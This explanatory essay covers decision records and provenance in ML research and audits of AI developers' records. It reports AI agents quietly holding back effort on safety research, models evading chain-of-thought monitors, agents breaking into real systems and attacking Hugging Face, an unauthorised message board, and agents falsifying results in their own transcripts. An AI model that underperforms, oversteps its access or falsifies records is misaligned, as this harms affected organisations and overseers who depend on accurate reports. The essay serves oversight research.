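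Teams often stop keeping decision records, or keep very few. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study by Buchgeher and colleagues of more than 900 GitHub repositories with decision records. About half had fewer than five records, which the researchers took as a sign that many teams give up after a trial. Some of these repositories may be small projects with few important decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) notes that the same study found adoption low but rising steadily. Where the practice lasted, several people usually shared the work.

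All of this research concerns software design, where a choice of database may last for years. Machine-learning teams make more decisions, and many last only until the next result. The closest evidence from machine learning is the experiment by Idowu and colleagues, in which students answered factual questions about their runs much more accurately with a good tracker. The benefit of decision records for machine learning is plausible but unmeasured. Researchers could measure it by repeating the experiment with questions about reasons, asked months later, and comparing teams that kept decision records with teams that didn't.

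### When is a record sufficient?

A team can fill in every field of a template and still produce a useless record. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, repeat the reasoning (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. His examples are decisions by organisations, such as accepting a disputed label in a dataset.

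He derives ten questions from these uses. Ruth's record has fields for most of them, such as who decided, on what material and with what result, but not for what the decision fails to establish. She could add, "Adopting this file doesn't show that cleaning improves the score," so that readers don't take "accepted" to mean "proven". Another question is why the matter was unsettled. Brandes argues that if nothing was unsettled, an ordinary log entry is enough, which is a useful test of whether to write a decision record.

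Brandes then tested how much of this a program can check. He made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with one defect. A basic check of the records' structure rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which included records with empty answers and contradictory references. He designed three more checks that caught the rest. Since he also designed the defects, this only shows that the checks work as intended.

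Two other invented records passed all the automatic checks, but each had a problem that the checks missed. In one, Brandes changed a split decision to a unanimous one, which someone could discover only by comparing the record with a log kept by another system. The other record was truthful, but the decision it described misapplied its own rule. A careful reader could find that mistake because the record contained both the rule and the evidence.

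Brandes also examined 25 real statements that online platforms had submitted to a European Union database to explain why they had restricted an item. A language model did the initial coding, and Brandes checked it himself. Eighteen of the statements did not explain in writing why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in a required field. Similarly, if Ruth had to fill in "expected result", she might write only "should help". Brandes tested no readers, so his work offers a reasoned standard for records but no evidence that meeting it helps people understand decisions better.

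### The cost of writing

The most obvious objection to decision records is that they take time. Nogueira and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 open-source projects, which found that developers rarely record the reasons for their designs, because documentation competes for time with fast-moving work.

The time spent keeping records depends mostly on how many decisions a team writes up. If the invented team spends ten minutes on each of twelve decision records and fifteen minutes on each of six weekly summaries, the total is three and a half hours. Three people working 40 hours a week for six weeks have 720 hours, so the records take about 0.5% of the team's time. Writing a ten-minute record for each of the 240 runs would take 40 hours, or nearly 6%, and few people would read those records.

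Nobody will ever need most records, but keeping them is worthwhile if the few that are needed save enough time. If writing a record takes ten minutes and reconstructing a missing reason takes five hours, the record saves time on average when the chance of needing it is more than one in thirty. The threshold may be lower for expensive training runs. The OPT-175B team put the cost of leaving its machines idle at $2,500 an hour, so a forgotten reason that leads to even one unnecessary hour of training costs far more than writing a note.

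These times are assumed, and some teams will write more slowly or rarely need to look back. A small project that ends in a week may not need decision records. Some of the benefit may also come immediately. *Architecture Decision Record* argues that writing may be even more valuable for clarifying a group's thinking than as a record, because it reveals disagreements. If Tomasz had read Ruth's draft on day 21, he might have mentioned that he was about to change the step size.

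### Reasons and rationalisations

People may also write down reasons that aren't their real ones. Ruth may want to use the cleaned data partly because she has spent days cleaning it. She will mention the faulty problems in her record, but probably not the days of work. She may not be aware that the work influenced her.

Writing the record early limits what she can change afterwards, though it doesn't solve this problem. Brandes observes that a reader can't distinguish an accurate record written late from a rationalisation. He cites a principle of American administrative law, which the Supreme Court restated in 2020, that courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A machine-learning team can adopt a similar rule by putting any new reason in a new, dated note. One of Brandes's automatic checks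 flags records made more than 24 hours after the decision, although someone could evade it by entering a false date.

Outside pressure can make records less honest. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on keeping records for accountability. Most of those who said this record-keeping had changed their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Fear of lawsuits may also lead people to leave things out. Teams can partly protect themselves by comparing decision records with logs that the decision's author doesn't control, such as the cluster's list of jobs.

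Several parts of Ruth's record are useful whatever her motives were. Anyone can check whether 7% of the problems failed the checking program, whether the old file exists and whether the new model gained 2 to 4 points. A team can also test its judgement over many decisions. Suppose the researchers choose each predicted range so that it should contain the result 80% of the time. Nine or ten out of twelve predictions should then be right. If the predictions are independent, bad luck would leave five or fewer right only about once in 250 times. A team with that record would have good reason to trust its predictions less, even if each came with a convincing explanation.

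## What changes when AI agents run the experiments?

lispmeister, the developer who found a log of about 200 commits useless for understanding the Cambrian project, was building it with an AI agent, a language model that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as a code editor or a command line. In eleven days, Cambrian went from a first specification to a system that passed 305 tests and in which 80% of the generated programs worked. lispmeister argues that no single person could have kept all of that in mind. The agent couldn't either, because it began each session with no memory of the previous ones.

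Both of them could refer back to the journal. Each of its 46 entries had to make sense on its own so that a new session could start from any of them. The agent recorded failures as they happened, and these records made it possible to see that six failed versions shared one fault. lispmeister estimates that signing off an entry and updating the index takes two or three minutes a session.

lispmeister also reports that a blog post written seventeen days after the failures of 3 April took every claim from a journal entry, with no need to remember anything. But the article containing this claim carries the date 15 April, only twelve days after those failures. Unless someone edited the article later, lispmeister got the interval wrong while praising a system for not relying on memory.

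### Why agents make a project harder to follow

A language model works from its context, the text it can currently use, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened, its earlier messages and the results of its commands. The context has a limited length, and when a long session fills it, the agent's software either clears part of it or compacts it by replacing the older text with a short summary. A summary might keep "smaller steps helped" but omit that they didn't help with two of the random seeds.

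The software may still store the full transcript of the agent's messages, reasoning, commands and results. However, the agent can't use the transcript unless a person or a rule makes it reopen the file.

An agent without a memory is likely to repeat itself. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses a research question, carries out the study and writes the paper. During development, two successive runs proposed many of the same questions. Fujimura counted seven matching pairs, although neither run had access to the other's list. Fujimura had separated the runs on purpose, but an agent whose context has been cleared is similarly cut off from its own earlier ideas.

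Giving an agent a summary of its past attempts doesn't always stop it from repeating failed ones. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared how often agents with and without such a summary repeated failed proposals. On a task of classifying signals from a scientific detector, agents with a plain summary repeated them least in two of three trials. On a simpler artificial task, the summary gave no such advantage.

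For people, the problem is instead the amount of work agents produce. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to research with AI agents, shows the screen of an agent more than eight hours into a session, with six training runs in progress at once. The team's longest session lasted over 20 hours without anyone stepping in.

The invented team made nearly six runs a day. At five minutes a run, reading each run's settings and scores would have taken about half an hour a day. If agents made the same 240 runs every two days, the reading would take ten hours a day, and the team would fall behind even if it did nothing else.

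In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) used agents to turn 1,000 machine-learning papers into tasks that other agents could try to improve on. The agents took 947,056 turns and submitted 239,506 computing jobs, and no human reviewed any paper at any stage. At 30 seconds per turn, a person would need nearly four years of full-time work to read them all. A typical paper took 730 turns, which would take about six hours to read at the same rate.

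### What an agent can write down as it works

Agents could also make it easier to keep track of a project. People leave reasons out of their records in large part because writing them down takes time away from other work. An agent's software can store every command and result automatically, and the agent can write a paragraph about each run in a few seconds. People would have needed 40 hours to write a decision record for each of the invented team's 240 runs, but an agent could write them all in a small fraction of that time.

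Automated research systems kept good records before language models existed. Ding and colleagues describe the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated experiments on yeast genes about two decades ago and stored its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form. A language-model agent has far more freedom in what it tries and how it describes its work, so its developers have to decide what it must record.

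Zimmer and colleagues do this with written rules. The agent reads an instruction file at the start of every session and maintains a to-do list and a running report of the experiments, derivations and analysis. The researcher inspects the report from time to time, changes the priorities and lets the agent continue. Because the researcher relies on the report to follow the project, any result the agent leaves out is effectively lost to them.

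Another of their rules is to change one variable per experiment. If the invented team had followed it, Ruth's new data and Tomasz's smaller steps would have gone into separate runs. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the framework with case studies in mathematics and deep learning. Researchers can work this way, as the case studies show, but we can't tell how much the report improves anyone's understanding without comparing the same work done without it. Zimmer and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, and that people still have to review the results rigorously.

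lispmeister's template adds a table in which the agent must write its prediction before each test and the measured result afterwards. In the example given, the agent expected a new automatic check to raise the share of working programs by 5 to 10 percentage points. The measured gain was 12 points, with 8 of 10 programs working. This is a much better entry than "it worked", but ten programs are too few to establish the gain. The figures imply a previous success rate of 68%, and at that rate, at least 8 out of 10 programs would work about a third of the time with no improvement at all.

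The template also forbids the agent from changing old entries. lispmeister believes that agents otherwise tend to describe a session as steady progress towards a solution and leave out the false starts. This is one developer's impression, but people do the same thing, and the rule helps with both agents and people.

### Letting other software keep the record

These rules depend on the agent following its instructions. A record that an agent can alter is not independent evidence of what it did. Wong therefore gave the job of recording to separate control software. The agent proposes experiments but does not write the ledger, a file to which the software adds one entry per trial and from which it never deletes anything. A trial goes as follows:

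1. The agent proposes one change to the training program and gives its reason.
2. A second program, called the worker, prepares the edit. The control software rejects it if it affects a file that must stay fixed, such as the data.
3. The control software marks the trial as pending, and the worker runs the training. If everything crashes, the mark remains, and the trial has to go into the ledger as a failure before another can begin.
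4. The control software reads the score. If it beats the best score so far, the software keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it.
5. The control software adds an entry to the ledger, whatever the outcome.

Each entry contains the proposal and the agent's reason, a hash of the edit, the score, the decision and the type of failure, if any. It also points to the edit and the training log, and includes more hashes for checking whether the trial is reproducible. An experiment tracker stores some of the same information, but it normally starts recording when a run begins, so it would miss a proposal that the software rejected at the second step.

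Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, ranging from a simple artificial classification problem to training a language model. The published percentages imply that the system kept about one change in six and that well over a third of the trials failed outright. The failure rate varied from 5% on the detector task to 70% on the language-model task, where all 120 trials in one group, made by an agent without a memory, failed.

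The ledger also revealed a fault that no score would have shown. Hashes of a task's state did not match the expected values, because a reset had failed. Wong then reran the affected experiments.

Wong compared the ledger with a system that logged only successful trials, to measure what a less complete record would lose. The ledger contained all 50 trials, while the other log lacked 43 of them. If all 50 had failed, the other log would have been empty, and readers couldn't have told from it whether anyone had run the experiment. The comparison favors the ledger, because an ordinary tracker would have kept many of the failed runs. But a team that reports only its best results leaves readers with a record much like the success-only log.

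Provenance was complete for every trial, though Wong points out that the design guarantees this. The 100% figure therefore confirms that the control software worked but doesn't measure the quality of the research. In one series of 20 trials on the detector task, a measure of how well the model separates two classes rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827. The software keeps any change that beats the previous best score, so it may keep one that did so by luck, and the ledger would then be complete and accurate even though the decision it recorded was mistaken.

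### Storing the state of the research

A different agent, or a person, may also take over a project a month after the first agent stops. The final paper is a poor starting point for the newcomer because it leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) proposes saving the state of the research itself, roughly as Git saves the state of code.

XScientist stores hypotheses, experiment attempts, observations, claims and reviews as separate objects, each with a type and links to related objects. Like Git, it computes each object's identifier from its contents. A checkpoint in this system is a saved state of the research, not of a model's weights. Saving a checkpoint adds new objects to the history but can't overwrite old ones.

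Suppose Tomasz's agent records the hypothesis that smaller steps will make training stable. It links the hypothesis to three runs, an observation from each, and the claim that smaller steps added 10 points. A week later, it finds that one of the runs also used Ruth's cleaned data. It adds a new claim, marks it as superseding the old one, and leaves the old one in place. Another agent can start a new line of work from any of these entries, including the abandoned ones.

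The links resemble those in the PROV standard, though Luo has not established a tested translation between the two. XScientist also has rules about what a claim needs before work can proceed. An audit can check at three levels:

- Trace: the claim links back to its recorded evidence.
- Replay: the record includes what somebody would need to run the experiment again.
- Verify: the record also contains the required reviews, approvals and reproductions.

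A claim can pass the replay check without anyone having repeated the experiment. Luo says that passing any of these checks does not make a claim true.

Luo tested XScientist by deliberately corrupting research records and counting how many faults its checks rejected, and how many undamaged records they rejected by mistake. Luo also compared it with ordinary Git and two simpler ways of detecting changed files. This is a sensible test of whether the system detects damage, but it didn't evaluate the purpose Luo describes, which is to let work recover and continue over a long period.

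XScientist also can't restore what nobody recorded. It may lose an abandoned line of work if someone removes the only label leading to it, as can happen in Git. The ban on overwriting applies to anyone using XScientist's interface, but whoever runs the system has direct access to the storage, so outsiders still have to trust the operator.

### Repeating a study from its records

Fujimura went further and had a second agent repeat each study from the first agent's records. The research agent keeps its records under version control and may only add to them. They include:

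- the plans and the choice of topic, committed before the experiments that depend on them
- a timeline of events and of every message from outside
- each claim, with its evidence and whether the work behind it was exploratory
- every call to another AI model, with the request, the response and the cost
- the software environment and deadlines
- labels for the first draft and final version, with hashes of the files
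- one program that regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI.

Because the plans are dated, a reader can check whether the agent's predictions came before its results.

The research agent had twelve hours to produce a draft. An AI reviewer using a different company's model then worked on a copy of the draft and its records. It reran the analysis, checked that the plans came before the results, looked for earlier research and wrote a review. The research agent then had two hours to respond.

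Fujimura reports five consecutive runs, each of which produced a revised paper whose results others can recompute. The agents recorded 77 candidate questions and their reasons for discarding the ones they didn't choose. No person gave research advice, although fixed messages passed on the review and restarted the agents when they reached their usage limits.

The records also show a flaw in the study. The first of the five was a pilot run, and Fujimura decided to count it after seeing three of the four later results. Fujimura discloses this as a departure from the registered plan. Readers could not have noticed it without a dated plan.

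Outside AI reviewers judged the five papers to be at or near scientific workshop standard, but they read only the papers. Fujimura cites other research which found that reviewers are much better at detecting problems such as leaked test data and results selected after the fact when they also have the code and logs. The favorable reviews are therefore weaker evidence than the recomputation.

### Does a complete record show that the work was sound?

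In Fujimura's study, the reviewer recomputed the results in every first draft and still found problems with how the agent had interpreted them, which the agent then corrected. This was possible because the record contained both the numbers and the conclusions, but a reader could not have seen from the numbers alone that the conclusions went too far.

Kosmos, an AI system that writes research reports, is a similar example. It links statements and figures in its reports to a publication or a computational notebook. Luo cites an assessment in which experts examined 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The other statements, about 21, had sources but were not judged accurate, so someone still has to check the sources.

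Stored reasons may also leave out what actually influenced the agent. In one of Fujimura's development runs, the agent proposed 15 research questions, and seven concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions placed the same kinds of constraint on the run itself, and Fujimura suspects that the agent took its topics from them. The agent could have given a sensible reason for choosing any of these questions without mentioning that influence. Fujimura could notice the pattern in the full list of candidates, but the reason for a single choice would not have revealed it. Ruth's decision record had the same weakness, because it omitted the days she had spent cleaning the data.

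A transcript may also include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but training can make this reasoning less reliable as evidence of the model's motives. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, the company had accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward calculation during training. The error affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and smaller shares for others. If rewards depend on the reasoning, a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic believes that the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor, though it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

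Even when the recorded reasons are sound, it's possible that nobody understood the work. A program can do much of the work of checking whether a record has everything a reader needs, but understanding has to be tested in a person. One way would be to ask Tomasz why his agent started a particular run and what he would expect to happen if the team undid the change. If he has to ask the agent, the team has a record but doesn't yet understand the result.

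Agents can do some of the reading needed to check progress. In the project by Lu and colleagues, each agent began by checking the previous agent's claimed progress and rejected whatever the files did not support. Agents sent work back after these checks at least once for 37% of the papers, so progress reports were often too optimistic, and other agents caught at least some of the errors. A final checking agent approved all 1,000 released tasks, but approval was a condition of release, so that figure is only weak evidence of how many errors remain.

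In 2023, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work, as cited by Ding and colleagues. Current models are much more capable, and Fujimura, like Lu and colleagues, used models from more than one developer to make shared blind spots less likely. But a person who reads only the checking agent's summary will know little beyond what that agent noticed.

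### The notebook nobody opened

An experiment at Anthropic shows what can happen when nobody reads a good record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic described the experiment in section 5.2.2 of its Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July.

The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* contains the fullest retelling. In a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic had assigned several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless but would make a model misbehave, so that researchers could learn to defend against it. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to a scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress through the scores, datasets and summaries.

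One agent became concerned that the task amounted to finding ways around safety monitoring. It recognised that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones. According to the essay's paraphrase, the agent recorded this decision in the shared notebook, apparently with its reasons. Other agents read the notebook and did the same, while the scores continued to look normal.

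About three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the explanation in the notebook. thezvi also describes a partial refusal that people discovered three days later by manually reviewing the notebook. The two accounts agree, but both rely on Anthropic's report, so they don't corroborate each other.

thezvi thinks that the agents' reluctance was understandable, given what Anthropic had asked them to do, and guesses that the failure lay in the process rather than in the model's values. On this view, an agent that is going to refuse should be free to say so openly. Anthropic was more troubled, because the agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first. Both concerns seem reasonable. The agents did write down what they were doing, but they wrote it where no person was looking, and nothing brought it to a researcher's attention.

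The notebook also helped cause the problem it documented, because agents with no memory of their own use a shared notebook both as a history of the project and as a source of instructions. One agent's decision became the starting point for the others, much as a mistaken claim in lispmeister's journal could mislead every later session until someone added a correction.

Anthropic could at least find out what had happened, because the entry was there. In another incident the essay describes, an agent outside the company's monitoring deleted many computing jobs. Execution logs were missing, and Anthropic could not determine exactly what the agent had intended.

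Irene might write a summary only once a week, but agents can do a great deal of work in three days. The scoring program did not help because the agents could keep their scores up by refining old techniques. Counting the new techniques they had tried would have measured the task better. The essay recommends that people also read randomly chosen raw outputs and logs, and not rely on examples the model selected.

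A small sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose a researcher reads ten random notebook entries a day. If a fifth of the entries mention the refusal, the chance of seeing at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only one entry in a hundred mentions it, the chance falls to about 10% a day, and the researcher would probably still have missed it after three days.

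## What have reviews of AI companies found when they went back to the records?

AI companies publish claims about how they trained their models and what their safety checks found. In 2025 and 2026, some companies and outside reviewers went back to the records and found mistakes in these claims. Sometimes nobody had recorded the relevant event. In other cases, the people who knew a fact hadn't passed it on, a program did something its developers hadn't intended, or nobody had read the evidence, as with the agents' notebook at Anthropic.

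### What training rewarded in Claude Opus 4

In a trial report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4, acting on its own, would do something harmful that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this "sabotage risk", concluded that it was very low, and asked METR to check the argument.

The argument relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons step by step before it answers or acts. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so a person or program reading the text would probably notice an attempt at serious sabotage. In one test, the model had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out its reasoning, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task.

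How reassuring this is depends on what training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model sometimes cheats at programming tasks and states its plan to do so in its chain of thought. If the scoring program checks only the finished code, training puts no direct pressure on what the model writes beforehand. If the program also checks the chain of thought and penalises the plan, the model can score better either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In both cases, anyone who reads its reasoning later will find no plan to cheat.

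As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model cheated on a task. A cheating model would mention it in its chain of thought 90% of the time, and an honest one never would. If the chain of thought doesn't mention cheating, the chance that the model cheated falls to about 1%. But if training has made a cheating model mention it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. A reviewer who doesn't know about the training will be far too confident that the model didn't cheat.

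METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that the model had not received negative rewards for reasoning about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

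Anthropic blamed internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions. It had no strict policy against this kind of pressure at the time, and it now thinks the training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It had moved away from the practice in newer models, and it credits METR with speeding up some changes.

This was mainly a failure of communication, since Anthropic could find the evidence once somebody asked a specific enough question. Neither organisation says when the misunderstanding began, but it continued after METR's review started on 20 August 2025, when Opus 4 had been in public use for about three months.

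METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and that one revealed no substantial inconsistency. The written follow-up question exposed the error. An employee may honestly share the company's mistaken belief, so their agreement is weak evidence unless they have direct knowledge of the training.

Even with the correction, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. But METR thought the model might have learned to leave bad motives out of its writing without needing to reason about hiding them. The public can't tell how strong the pressure was, because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

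### The error in Claude Mythos Preview's training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave details of the error that had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the reward calculation. The company had meant to keep the two apart, with a limited exception for some filtered training examples, but the reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, or attempts at a task. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

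The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had lasted through the training of three models. In describing the error, Anthropic doesn't say when it began or how it was discovered. The size is also uncertain, because the August estimate that thezvi cites is 5.1%.

Reward code that has access to a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily use it. But in some cases the code included preference models, which predict how much people will like a response, and Anthropic accepts that these would have supervised the reasoning to some extent. In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the effect was significant.

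Anthropic's tests can't establish what effect the error had. In one, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't harm its performance, which suggests that it wasn't using a hidden code there. In another, the model completed a secret side task without detection in about 3.8% of cases with a long chain of thought, compared with roughly none for earlier models. That suggests slightly better control over what it writes, but more capable models might improve at this anyway. To isolate the effect, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the error, which would be far more expensive than the reruns the invented team needed.

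Even a second training run might inherit habits from older models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had themselves learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A record linking each model to the transcripts it learned from would show which models might have inherited that habit, but not how much of it.

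### How cheaply could a check have found it?

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). Redwood points out that Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error of this kind in Opus 4.6, and thinks that discovery should have led to a check for others. It worries that similar mistakes will become more dangerous as models become more capable and AI does more of the development work.

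Redwood estimates that somebody who read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received, and who knew that the chain of thought shouldn't be there, would probably have found the later error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of seeing none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. Even 36 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty episode.

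Redwood thinks it should have taken one person a few hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to build a process that would catch most faulty tasks before training. This may be slightly optimistic, because the error seems to have affected a smaller share of episodes in those models. If the share was 1%, checking 100 episodes would have revealed the error about 63% of the time. Redwood also suspects, though it calls this speculation, that many groups inside the company were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

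Reading samples would not have worked for the smaller error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000. A person would need to read about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that rare. Redwood Research instead suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes.

Anthropic calls the fault a technical error, and the available evidence fits that description. The company evidently had usable records, because it could estimate how many episodes the error had affected and say which tasks they came from. But nobody had compared what the reward code received with what it was supposed to receive.

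Anthropic doesn't think this and other errors it found created significant safety risks, but it says the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. It also doesn't treat reading a model's reasoning as a reliable way to detect harmful intentions, and Redwood accepts that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend heavily on this evidence. The Redwood author guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Claude sometimes reasons in its final output, which the reward code is supposed to see, so ordinary training may have shaped its reasoning too.

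### Safety filters that left no log

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect certain kinds of text, to block exchanges that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the company's models. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

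In an engineering failure, a setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. A search of the classifiers' log for dangerous exchanges on these platforms would have found none, whether or not the contractors had asked for anything dangerous. To reveal the gap, the log would have needed an entry for every classifier run, including those that found nothing.

Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. At the time, the company rated the risk from its models as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", which is one step worse on its scale.

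The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers so that developers can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few potentially dual-use conversations, but no clear misuse.

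This is reassuring, but some uncertainty remains about the red-teaming transcripts. If about 35 of the 378 had contained misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that a dangerous person could probably have got a red-teaming job through one of its vendors, so there might well have been one among the red-teamers. The transcripts also can't show why people asked their questions or what they did with the answers.

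Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 compare the draft August report with internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review describing one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail. A check like this takes little time and can cover a lot of material, but a company's own model is not an outside reviewer.

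### What the figure of 141,000 counts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500.

According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. That error caused the breaches, which went unnoticed because no one read the transcripts recording what the models did.

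The July review missed a fourth incident because the AI agents searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, before METR had begun its investigation. The breach had happened in January 2026 and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The wider search is better evidence than the July one, though a breach could still have gone undetected if the first scan missed the signs or Claude misjudged the transcript.

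Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the breaches. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on those statements.

Its researchers had tested those statements by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with some of the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing with its task. An automatic monitor that relied on the model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning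 convinced it that the systems were simulated.

Even a complete transcript can therefore contain a misleading reason, as a person's decision record can. The researchers could test the reason only because they had both the transcript and a working copy of the model. They still could not find a single cause in the model's training.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and a Redwood researcher contracted by METR investigated how the agents had behaved, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't examine.

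By the end, the researchers had two main records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth.

The researchers had far less at first. OpenAI began with about 80 transcripts and later added about 200, selected by searching for signs of the attack. During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete this set was by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and at first the team could find the author of only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

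For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The researchers repeated the test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to the agent responsible. This is a good way to test any collection of records. The invented team, for example, could pick random jobs from the computing cluster's list and check whether each appears in the experiment tracker.

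The larger set changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of the command results in their own transcripts. They could also then piece together the order of the agents' larger projects. If they had stopped after the first two days, they would have missed this and might not have known that anything was missing.

Some gaps remained in the records. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times, and they had only 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method against. Technical resets had erased part of the record of what some agents did. On 6 July, before the main attack, OpenAI replaced a server in response to an earlier security problem, and the replacement wiped an older message board. OpenAI said that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the days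 before the replacement, but the researchers could not verify this.

METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results. The falsified results it found were from small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrative control of the system that stored it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out. Wong's separate control software keeps a ledger that the agent doesn't write, which is designed to reduce this kind of doubt.

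The researchers also had difficulty reading the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers had AI agents do most of the analysis, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect that other errors remain.

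The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but are not confident they would have detected it.

OpenAI agreed the scope with the researchers and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the account. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting reviewers affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

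### What outside reviewers need

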